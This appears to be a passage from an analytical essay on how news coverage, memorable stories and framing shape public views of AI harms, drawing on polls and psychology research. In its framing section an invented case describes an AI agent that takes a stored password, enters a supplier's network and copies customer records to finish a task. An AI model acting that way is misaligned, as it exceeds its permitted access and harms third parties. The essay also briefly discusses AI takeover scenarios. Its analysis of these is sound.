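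Agenda-setting can weaken as audiences spread across more outlets, but only if the outlets cover different things, since their readers might then acquire different lists of problems. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, examined American online media in 2015 and found their agendas highly alike. Partisan websites led, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were more likely to follow them than to set the agenda.

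That was well before the current wave of AI coverage, and news habits keep changing. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely American voters, 46% said they used local television news to keep up with current affairs, 40% said social media, and 17% said traditional national newspapers. Researchers who count AI stories in elite newspapers are therefore studying coverage that most voters don't read, although some of it presumably reaches them through other outlets.

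### Attributes and priming

Second-level agenda-setting is the theory that when news coverage emphasizes certain features of an issue, people come to associate those features with it. If most AI stories are about lost jobs, the theory predicts that people will tend to think of lost jobs when they think of AI.

The polls can be compared with news coverage only loosely. In the 27-country study, negative AI articles covered societal risks, including economic harm and political manipulation, about 27 times as much as environmental ones. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, reported by Newsmax, 77% of American adults worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% worried about permanent job losses, and 61% worried about the electricity AI needs. Second-level agenda-setting would predict this order but not the size of the differences, since political chaos worried only about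 1.3 times as many people as electricity use did.

This may be because the pollsters named each risk in turn. An open question about what comes to mind when people hear "AI" would be a much better test, and coders could compare the answers with the attributes in news stories.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults to choose which concerned them more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents. Human misuse was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. The poll followed what Quinnipiac described as recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but those agents had not become most people's main concern. A single poll cannot show whether the share worried about agents had grown.

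Heavy coverage of an issue may also have an effect called priming, in which people give the issue more weight when they judge a political leader, even if their view of how the leader has handled it doesn't change. Suppose a voter rates the president 6 out of 10 on the economy and 2 out of 10 on AI. If the economy counts for 90% of her overall rating and AI for 10%, she gives him 5.6. After months of AI stories, the weights might be 60% and 40%, and her overall rating would fall to 4.4, although her ratings on the two issues hadn't changed.

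In the television experiments, viewers who had seen extra stories about a problem gave more weight to President Jimmy Carter's performance on that problem when they judged him overall.

Priming could matter for President Donald Trump because 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported. That figure alone doesn't show priming, which would require evidence that people's views on AI predicted their overall approval of Trump better after a period of heavy coverage than before it. Many polls can't be used for this test because they don't ask about the president's handling of AI. In June, for example, Puck asked voters about Trump's handling of the economy, immigration and foreign policy, but not AI.

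### How important Americans say AI is

AI can look like a leading issue or a negligible one, depending on who answers a poll and how much the question prompts them. At one extreme, 1% of respondents named technology in Gallup's open question. Listing AI as an option does not necessarily raise the figure. Puck's poll included AI in a list of 16 issues, and 1% of respondents chose it as the biggest issue facing the country, while another 3% put it second. The cost of living was first or second for 46%.

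People give AI more importance when they can rate each issue separately. In October, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their midterm vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) but close to abortion (46%), gun policy (45%) and the size of government (43%), so its exact rank means little. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup report from the end of October, Saad (2026) put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top.

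Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by David Shor, used a much longer list. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year. It had passed guns, climate change and abortion, whereas in Pew's results it was slightly behind guns and abortion. Despite the different headlines, AI was between 60% and 75% of the way down all three lists. In Puck's survey, it came joint 10th of 16 if first and second choices are counted together.

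| Poll | Who answered | Task | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | Adults | Name the country's most important problem | 1% named technology |
| Puck, June 2026 | Likely voters | Choose the biggest of 16 issues | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Registered voters | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% "very important" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Voters | Say whether AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% said it could |
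| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first two rows measure salience and the last two measure concern. Pew's question falls between them because it names AI but measures how much AI matters to a decision.

A fear can also look new because a survey has just started asking about it. The Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. In April 2026, 51.9% of adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would damage politics, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared that it would damage the economy, the seventh. But this was the first time Chapman had included specific questions about AI, so the same fears might have ranked as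 high in 2025 if the survey had asked about them.

Repeated questions give the best evidence of change. The 62% in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll was about the same as in August 2025, despite a year of heavy coverage. The August poll surveyed 4,446 adults, while the October figure is for voters, so the comparison could easily miss a shift of a few points. Quinnipiac asked adults the same question in March and September 2026. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

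These steady results are compatible with agenda-setting, which is a theory about salience. Combined with the rise that Blue Rose measured, they fit Cohen's idea rather well, because people's opinions of AI stayed much the same while AI became more important to them. A yes-or-no question can also miss a change in intensity, since a voter who vaguely agreed in 2025 that AI could get out of control, and is now very worried about it, would answer "yes" both times.

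But the evidence that AI's importance rose because of news coverage is weak. An issue near the bottom of a list of 39 can overtake several others with a small increase, and Gizmodo's report does not give the survey dates or AI's earlier rank. Events that year could also have affected people directly. To test the theory, researchers would need monthly data on both the number of AI stories and the issue's importance over the same period.

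WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Concern has not always risen, though. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults.

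The gap between the parties depends on which AI harm pollsters mention. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. After the November midterms, Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research surveyed voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about misleading political content made with AI. According to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026), 69% of Democrats and more than 75% of Republicans were concerned. The survey cannot show whether the national figures changed after October, because it covered only three states and asked about one harm. But it suggests that Republicans are not generally indifferent to what AI does, even though fewer of them call it very important to their vote.

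### Job fears and direct experience

Job loss is the AI harm for which pollsters can best compare news coverage with people's experience. Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete. The share who said they did was 13% in 2017, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. It rose to 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, put it at 27%, up seven points in a year.

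News coverage or experience with AI might explain the latest rise. General gloom about the economy probably doesn't, because workers' worries about layoffs, shorter hours, lower wages and benefit cuts stayed largely stable over the same year. Among college graduates, worry about technology rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023. ChatGPT appeared during those two years and gave graduates both a lot to read about AI and a tool that could do some of their work, so the timing can't separate the effects of coverage and experience.

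Across four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it only a few times a month or year. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, concludes that using AI raises anxiety, except among workers with well-structured management. Another possible explanation is that people in the most exposed occupations use AI more and also have better reason to worry.

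The workplace also seems to matter. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reported that 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. The overall figure dates from February 2026 and was 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY. Employees in organisations that had adopted AI were also more likely to say their employer was letting people go (23%, against 16% elsewhere). Some of them may be worried by what they see at work, regardless of news coverage.

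In the Chapman survey, people who used AI at least weekly were less likely to fear its effect on politics than people who never used it (46% compared with 55%), the reverse of the pattern for jobs. One possible explanation is that people who use a chatbot at work learn what it could do to their occupation but very little about its effect on elections, so non-users' views of the political risk depend more on what they hear from others. As Gazzetta's report notes, the difference is only a correlation.

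People also judge the country's prospects differently from their own. SAN cites Fox News polling in which 59% of registered voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, while 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing their own job in that time. Most people cannot observe the national labour market, so they learn about it from news, politicians or other people. They know much more about their own workplace. Agenda-setting should therefore affect their view of the national job market more than their view of their own job. The gap fits that prediction, though people may also just be optimistic about themselves.

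Opposition to data centres is harder to assign to either source. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten adults opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Among registered voters surveyed by Pew, 61% disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Most of these people presumably don't live beside a data centre, so they were imagining a local harm rather than reporting one. In Puck's survey, 78% believed that data centres strained the local power grid too much and 74% that they used too much local water, though few people could have checked either claim for themselves.

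Mentioning AI may increase opposition to data centres. Puck found that 62% of likely voters opposed a data centre for AI in their community, while 53% opposed one for digital services such as searches and video. After respondents had answered questions about the drawbacks and read arguments in favour, opposition fell to 58% for the AI data centre and 48% for the digital services one. There was no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so answering the same question twice could account for some of the drop.

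Despite this opposition, only 1% of the same voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue. They may dislike data centres without thinking they are very important. Some may have counted the harm under another issue, as can happen with Gallup's open question. Someone who blames a data centre for her electricity bill, or someone wrongly refused benefits by a scoring system, can choose the cost of living.

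## How memorable stories change the judged likelihood of AI harms

People can think an AI harm is important without thinking it is common. Agenda-setting research deals with importance, not with how many break-ins or refused benefits people think there are. The availability heuristic is the theory that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. If this is right, a few gripping stories about AI agents could make break-ins seem more common than they are, while a harm that produces only dull stories would seem rare.

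### Famous names and the letter K

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that judging frequency by ease of recall often works well, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes examples easy to recall.

In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. They asked 99 listeners whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

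Someone who reads 19 gripping stories about break-ins and 20 forgettable ones about refused benefits might likewise believe she has read more about break-ins. But the two groups of names were almost the same size, so a small advantage in memory was enough to produce a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show that people would make the same mistake with five famous names and 34 obscure ones.

Tversky and Kahneman found a larger error when they asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or third letter of a word. Most people chose the first position, and the median estimate for each letter was two to one in its favour. All five are more common in third place, K about twice as common, but words that start with a given letter are much easier to think of. When later researchers compared first and second positions, people's answers generally followed the true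 proportions, although they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

### Ease of recall or number of examples?

The listeners who misjudged the lists may have noticed how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have recalled more of them. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed an experiment for which these two explanations predicted opposite results. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either six or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. The students could easily think of six examples but found it hard to think of 12.

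Students who listed 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than those who listed six, at 5.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3. Students who listed unassertive behaviour showed the reverse pattern, rating their assertiveness at 6.2 after 12 examples and 5.2 after six. Apparently, those who struggled to think of 12 examples concluded that the behaviour was not typical of them. By the same logic, a campaigner who asks an audience to think of 12 people harmed by benefits software might leave them believing that the harm is rare.

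The result has not held up well. It was only marginally significant in the first experiment, and a second one with 158 students found a smaller difference. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a later project repeated 12 experiments in a large national sample, and only this one, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated another of the original experiments with 661 people and found no evidence of an effect on participants' assertiveness ratings.

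Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many studies of the effect and found that it was moderate, even after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that don't. Replication Index, a blog strongly critical of this literature, recalculated the average effect and found it was close to zero. It reported that 83% of 128 published tests were statistically significant, but estimated from its model that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

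These failures cast doubt on whether the feeling that recall is easy affects people's judgments, but memorable stories could still raise a reader's estimate because she recalls more of them. Schwarz and colleagues cite the objection that this would make the heuristic trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind. It is less trivial for people studying the news, who want to know which stories come to mind and why. Replication Index also suggests that the students' opinions of themselves may have been too settled to shift, and that ease might matter more when people know little about a subject. Few people have a settled opinion about how often AI agents break into networks, so ease might still affect their estimates.

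### What people think kills Americans

Psychologists can compare people's estimates of how many die from each cause with official counts. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. The participants had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon campus newspaper. To give one group a sense of scale, the researchers told them that road accidents killed 50,000 a year. They also counted how many deaths from each cause a local daily newspaper reported.

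The table gives that group's estimates (as geometric means, which limit the influence of very high guesses) for seven of the causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths a year | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
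| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People overestimated most rare causes of death and underestimated most common ones. The news may not be responsible for this, since people who are unsure of the numbers tend to avoid extreme answers. But that general pattern doesn't explain some other errors, such as the belief that floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people made such errors because some causes got more exposure than others, or were easier to remember or imagine.

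People in the study underestimated homicide deaths, putting them at less than half the real number. They underestimated other, similarly common causes by more, so the homicide estimate was high relative to the curve that best fitted all the estimates. Writers often cite the study as proof that people overestimate dramatic deaths such as homicide, but this is true only in that relative sense.

Suicide killed more people than homicide, but the newspaper reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide. It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and tuberculosis. In a companion article in 1979, Combs and Slovic similarly found that newspapers greatly underreported disease and overreported violent and often catastrophic events, such as tornadoes, fires and homicides.

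American news outlets still cover causes of death out of proportion to how many people they kill. Our World in Data compared causes of death with articles published in 2023 by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News, leaving out articles that mentioned a cause only in passing. Homicides and drug overdoses got heavy coverage relative to the number of deaths they caused, while heart disease and cancer got little, according to FlowingData's *mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025).

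### Pachur's reanalysis

Lichtenstein and colleagues compared people's estimates for dramatic and undramatic causes of death by eye, without a statistical test of whether people misjudged the two kinds differently. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on their data. He also searched more than 800 articles for replications and found two that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death. One was in Germany with 45 participants, and the other was in Switzerland with 85.

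He put the causes in order by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, with the lowest ranked 1, and converted each rank to a scale from 0 to 1:

relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

Subtracting a cause's relative rank in actual deaths from its relative rank in the news shows how far the news misplaced it. The same subtraction works for people's estimates. Applied to the full set of 41 causes in the Oregon study, using the newspaper count and the group told about road accidents, the formula gives these figures for homicide and diabetes:

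| Cause of death | Actual deaths | Estimates | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The participants erred in the same direction as the newspaper, but by half as much or less. The newspaper placed homicide 0.25 too high, and the participants placed it 0.125 too high. The newspaper placed diabetes 0.575 too low, and the participants placed it 0.175 too low.

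Across the three studies, Pachur found very strong evidence that the media ranked dramatic causes too high compared with undramatic ones, by about a quarter of the scale. People's estimates showed almost no such difference (0.03), and the evidence favoured no difference by about seven to one. The original American participants showed the expected bias, but the Germans and the Swiss did not.

The number of cases people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Relying on these cases was sensible, because they matched the true ranking of causes by number of deaths somewhat better than media coverage did. Pachur concludes that people may discount what they remember from the media because they doubt it is a good guide to frequency. If so, the distortion arises mainly when editors choose what to print, and readers undo much of it.

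His subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", overstates the evidence. People in all three studies still made large errors, and only the specific bias towards dramatic deaths was missing from the pooled results. When he added eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of media coverage, the evidence still leaned towards no difference but was inconclusive. One of his two measures of drama then showed a small effect in the expected direction. He also accepts that the media may influence people's priorities and worries, even if their estimates of deaths stay the same.

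His finding may not carry over to AI, because people personally know of fewer cases. Almost everyone knows somebody who has had heart disease. If the 20,000 people wrongly refused benefits lived in a country of 50 million, where each person knows 150 others, only about 6% of the population would know at least one of them, and some of those would never hear that software was responsible. Even fewer people would know someone affected by twenty break-ins at large organisations, and nobody can know a victim of human extinction because it has never happened. Lost jobs are again an exception, since many people can ask friends and colleagues about them.

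### A fair memory of unfair coverage

A reader who depends on the news for her picture of AI can badly misjudge how common different events are, even if her memory doesn't favor one kind of story over another. In the invented coverage described earlier, newspapers ran 300 stories about the 20 break-ins and 20 stories about the 20,000 refusals. Suppose she comes across a tenth of these stories at random and remembers half of what she reads, whatever the subject. On average, she will recall 15 stories about break-ins and one about refusals, which is a fair sample of the news. If she assumes it also reflects how often the events happen, she will think break-ins are 15 times as common as refusals, when refusals are 1,000 times as common as break-ins.

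Her error has two possible sources, which multiply:

remembered ratio = true ratio × ratio of stories per case × ratio of chances of being remembered

For break-ins compared with refusals, this gives 1/1,000 × 15,000 × 1 = 15. If stories about break-ins were also twice as memorable, the result would be 30. Coverage would then contribute a factor of 15,000 and memory only a factor of two, so teaching her to remember dull stories as well as exciting ones would barely help.

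She could correct her estimate if she knew how heavily newspapers covered each harm. They printed 15 stories per break-in and one story per 1,000 refusals, so dividing the number of stories by these rates would give her the right totals. But she can't learn from the newspapers how many cases they missed. Trying to avoid the bias may not be enough either. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told people to avoid the biases in their estimates of deaths, people couldn't do it.

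The example assumes that she counts stories and ignores their contents. A single article reporting all 20,000 refusals would completely correct her estimate if she remembered the number.

### Does vividness matter by itself?

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found surprisingly little evidence that a vivid story influences people more than a dull one with the same facts, although journalists and campaigners tend to assume it does. Pictures and colourful language mostly did not change people's judgements. Stories about individuals often influenced people more than statistics did, but Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, because people may just be bad at using statistics.

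Researchers have since compared how stories about individuals and statistics affect people's concern about AI risks. They drafted short stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency. The subjects included biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one story each, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

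Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose significantly more after the stories about a victim. (Significant here means unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference can still be small.) People also rated the victim stories as more vivid. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and concluded that vividness explained the difference in concern.

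The mediation analysis is the weaker part of the study. The researchers controlled which version people read but not how vivid they found it, so the link between vividness and concern is only a correlation. People might have called the story vivid because it had already alarmed them. A story about one victim may also raise concern because it arouses more sympathy than a set of figures or is easier to follow. A stronger test would keep the same victim in every version and change only the amount of concrete detail.

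The experiment also measured how concerned people were, not how common they thought the harms were. A reader can become more worried about wrongful arrests without believing they happen more often. The results are good evidence that the choice of story affects how worried people say they are soon afterwards, but they don't show that victim stories make AI harms seem more common.

The subjects of the experiment's stories matter as much as its result in assessing the complaint that vivid stories favour science-fiction dangers. Reporters can make present harms vivid by finding a victim to write about. Human extinction has no victims yet, which should put it at a disadvantage, but writers can invent some. The most compelling story in the experiment was about an imagined future victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design.

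### Judging what has never happened

Nobody can recall an AI takeover, so people can't judge its likelihood from past examples. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that in such cases people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. They treat the event as impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable story, and as probable if they can think of several or of one that is especially convincing. They tend to consider only simple stories in which few things change, and once they have a convincing one, they find it harder to think of others.

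Tversky and Kahneman's ideas about unique events are more speculative. They presented these ideas as directions for further research, and all ten experiments in their 1973 paper used questions with a correct answer, such as how many names or paths there were.

Their ideas suggest how fiction could make AI harms seem more likely. They assumed that many readers had seen a film in which an accident or malfunction started a nuclear war, and had felt afterwards that such a war was more likely. A film about AI could have the same effect, because it supplies a chain of events that most viewers would struggle to invent. The Minnesota truck driver who brought up "Terminator" had a story of machine takeover in mind, but his remark doesn't show that the film made him more afraid. He may already have been uneasy about self-driving trucks and then thought of the best-known film about machines taking over.

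Films might also narrow what people can imagine. A viewer who pictures armed robots may find it harder to think of a takeover in which companies and governments gradually hand decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them too much to switch them off.

A detailed plot can also seem more likely than it is. Suppose a film's plot needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step may look plausible to the audience, but the probability of the whole plot is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The danger of a takeover is larger than the danger of any one plot, however, because it includes all the other ways a takeover could happen:

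chance of takeover = chance of the plots people imagine + chance of all the others

Suppose someone watches a film about a robot uprising and then gives such an uprising a 10% chance, when the true figure is 1%. She never considers any other way AI could cause harm. If the other ways add up to 2%, the true total is 3% and she is too worried. If they add up to 20%, the true total is 21% and she is not worried enough. In both cases, she overestimates the chance of an uprising by 9 percentage points because of the film.

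### Two opposite uses of the theory

People who think the public worries too much about AI takeover can explain this with the availability heuristic. They can argue that films and alarming headlines have made takeover easy to picture, so it seems more likely than it is. They can also cite Tversky and Kahneman's point that people dwell on extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and that dwelling on an outcome can make it seem more probable.

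Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the heuristic to reach the opposite conclusion in a 2008 essay on biases in judging global risks. He argued that people dismiss human extinction too easily because nobody can remember an example of it. He drew on a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, which found that the people managing them seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Tversky and Kahneman quote the same research on the page where they discuss the film about nuclear war.

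The 20 break-ins could have both effects on the same person. They would give her examples of AI agents doing harm, so a 21st break-in would seem likely. If none of the 20 had done much damage, they might also convince her that AI agents can't do anything worse.

The availability heuristic can't settle which side is right, because it explains how people arrive at an estimate, not whether the estimate is correct. Lichtenstein and colleagues could tell when people overestimated or underestimated deaths because they had official statistics. Nobody has such figures for AI takeover, and forecasters also have to rely partly on what they can imagine. A safety researcher who has spent years writing takeover scenarios will find them easy to picture, while an engineer who uses AI every day without serious trouble can recall hundreds of reassuring examples.

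Tversky and Kahneman thought that even for a unique event, a psychologist who knew which heuristics someone had used might be able to tell whether their estimate of its likelihood was likely too high or too low. This could work if all the known influences pushed the estimate in the same direction. With AI, fiction plausibly pushes estimates up and the lack of past cases pushes them down, and it is unclear which influence is stronger.

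Researchers could measure the effect of fiction by randomly assigning some people to watch a film about AI and asking everyone a few weeks later how likely an AI takeover is. Comparing the two groups would show how far the film moved people's estimates. Judging whether it made those estimates more accurate would require evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

### Dread and the unknown

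People can also be afraid of something without overestimating how often it happens. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the causes-of-death studies, and his colleagues explored a different explanation of fear by asking people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. Hazards high in "dread" seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Hazards high in "unknown risk" seem new, hard to observe and poorly understood, with effects that may be delayed. Dread was especially closely linked to how risky people considered a hazard.

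In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated nuclear power as the riskiest item on a long list, while experts considered it much less risky. Yet the students and League members also thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so their fear did not come from overestimating its usual death toll. Imagining a disaster probably still contributed to their fear, since many of them believed one could kill a very large number of people.

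AI takeover would presumably score high on both dread and unknown risk. The benefit refusals would score high on unknown risk, because claimants can't see how the software works, but lower on dread, because they harm people one at a time. Slovic's theory therefore predicts that people will fear break-ins by AI agents more than wrongly refused benefits if the break-ins seem harder to control and more likely to end in catastrophe. This could be true even if people knew exactly how many of each had happened.

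To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask people how much they fear each harm, tell them the true totals of 20 and 20,000, and ask again. If people feared break-ins more only because they thought them more common, the gap in fear should shrink or reverse. If dread was the cause, most of the gap should remain.

In existing studies, it is hard to separate how easily a risk comes to mind from how much people dread it. Pachur notes that some features earlier researchers used to identify dramatic deaths, such as catastrophic potential, are also features of dread. A film about killer robots could well make an AI takeover both easier to imagine and more dreadful.

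Accurate figures can correct a mistaken belief about how common a harm is, but they are less likely to reassure someone who already knows the figures and objects to being exposed to a danger she can't control.

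## How framing changes what an AI harm is taken to be

Two people can know about the same AI break-in and agree on how often such break-ins happen, yet disagree about what kind of problem it was. One may think a company sold faulty software, while the other thinks machines are slipping out of human control. Framing research studies how the way a story is told produces such differences. A frame is a selection of aspects of an event that defines a problem, names its cause, judges it and suggests a remedy. Reporters must choose one because no article can cover everything about an event.

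### Different words or different facts?

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. They described the programmes to 152 people in terms of lives saved, and to another 155 in terms of deaths.

| Description | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the certain outcome |
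|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two descriptions are equivalent, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by suggesting that people think in gains and losses, and that each extra life gained or lost affects them a little less than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives:

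- When people read about lives saved, the certain outcome feels worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2. Saving 200 people looks better.
- When they read about deaths, the certain outcome feels as bad as √400, or 20, and the gamble ⅔ × √600, or about 16.3. The gamble looks less bad.

Some psychologists doubt that people read the two descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. David Mandel found in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200", though others dispute his interpretation.

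Researchers call it equivalence framing when the same facts are described in different words. For example, if an AI scoring system makes 20,000 mistakes on a million applications, the agency using it can say it is right 98% of the time, and a critic can say it is wrong 2% of the time.

In emphasis framing, the writer stresses some aspects of a subject over others. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes a classic 1997 study in which Nelson and colleagues had people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One version stressed the Klan's right to speak and the public's right to listen, and the other stressed the danger of violence. People who read the free speech version were more willing to allow the rally.

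Almost everyone who talks about "framing AI" means emphasis framing. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, sorted 300,000 words of talk about AI from the EU, the UK and the US and found four dominant frames, which he called Journey-Race, Journey, War and Building. He argued that each frame implies its own view of who is responsible and what counts as success. A politician who describes AI as a race is making a different claim from one who describes it as a building project. Critics who object that newspapers frame AI as a threat to humanity and not as a source of discrimination are comparing stories about different harms.

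The two kinds of framing also differ in whether the reader is making a mistake. Someone who approves of the scoring system at "98% right" and rejects it at "2% wrong" has contradicted herself, unless she took the phrases to mean different things. Someone who opposes the Klan's rally after reading about violence has been given a reason to oppose it. She may be badly informed if that is the only reason she hears, but she isn't being irrational.

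### One break-in told four ways

In the standard account, which Robert Entman gave in 1993, frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgements and suggest remedies, although a frame need not do all four.

In one of the 20 invented break-ins, a delivery company lays off four technicians and gives their night work to an AI agent. One night an update fails. To complete it, the agent takes a supplier's password from an old file, logs in to the supplier's network and copies 5,000 customer records. Four reporters could each describe this event accurately and still present it as a different problem.

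| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect | The software had no working limit on where it could log in | The developer tested it badly | The developer was careless | A software fix, and compensation for the supplier | Whether a more capable agent would get around the fix |
| Loss of control | An AI system did something nobody had told it to do | Developers can't reliably keep agents within limits | It is reckless to release what you can't control | Licences, a guaranteed off switch or a pause in development | The password that somebody left in an old file |
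| Crime | Private records were copied without permission | The people running the agent let it enter another firm's network | The supplier's customers were wronged and someone should answer for it | Prosecution and tighter security | Whether anyone intended it |
| Labour issue | A company replaced four people with software that nobody watched | Managers wanted to cut costs | The company put savings ahead of its staff and customers | Rules on staffing and human supervision | That an agent which replaced nobody could have done the same |

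None of the four reporters has written anything false. Their readers could be equally worried about the break-in and still want different people to deal with it.

A frame can change as people repeat it, particularly if they drop part of it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives the example of someone who warns that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate AI companies strictly. Listeners may remember only that superintelligence is coming. Without the call for regulation, the message may excite investors who want to build it first. The paper points to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start the company, although Yudkowsky has long argued for slowing AI down.

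Their study combined computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts with 57 interviews. They interviewed 44 AI professionals in 2021, 2023 or both years, so they could ask about AI before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found three main disputes:

- Method: whether AI is something experts design from the top down, or something whose abilities emerge from huge amounts of data and computing power.
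- Mind: whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker.
- Morality: whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

All three affect how people would describe the delivery company's break-in. If the agent is a tool, somebody misused it or built it badly. If it is more like a coworker, people can ask what it was trying to do. If its abilities emerged from training, even the developers might not have known what it could do, which makes the loss-of-control frame easier to accept. These links are plausible, but Anthis and colleagues did not measure whether any frame changes what people believe or how companies build AI.

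### Who gets the blame

Shanto Iyengar, who ran the television experiments on agenda-setting, later studied how news affects people's views about responsibility. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he distinguished episodic frames, which present an issue through a particular case or event, from thematic frames, which set it in the wider context of trends, causes and policies. A report on one family that can't pay its heating bill is episodic, while one on national poverty rates and welfare cuts is thematic.

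Iyengar showed people different versions of television news stories and asked who was responsible for causing the problem and for solving it. People tended to hold individuals responsible after episodic stories and pointed more to society and government after thematic ones. The effect was clear for poverty but not for every issue. People mostly blamed unemployment on economic conditions and government after either kind of story.

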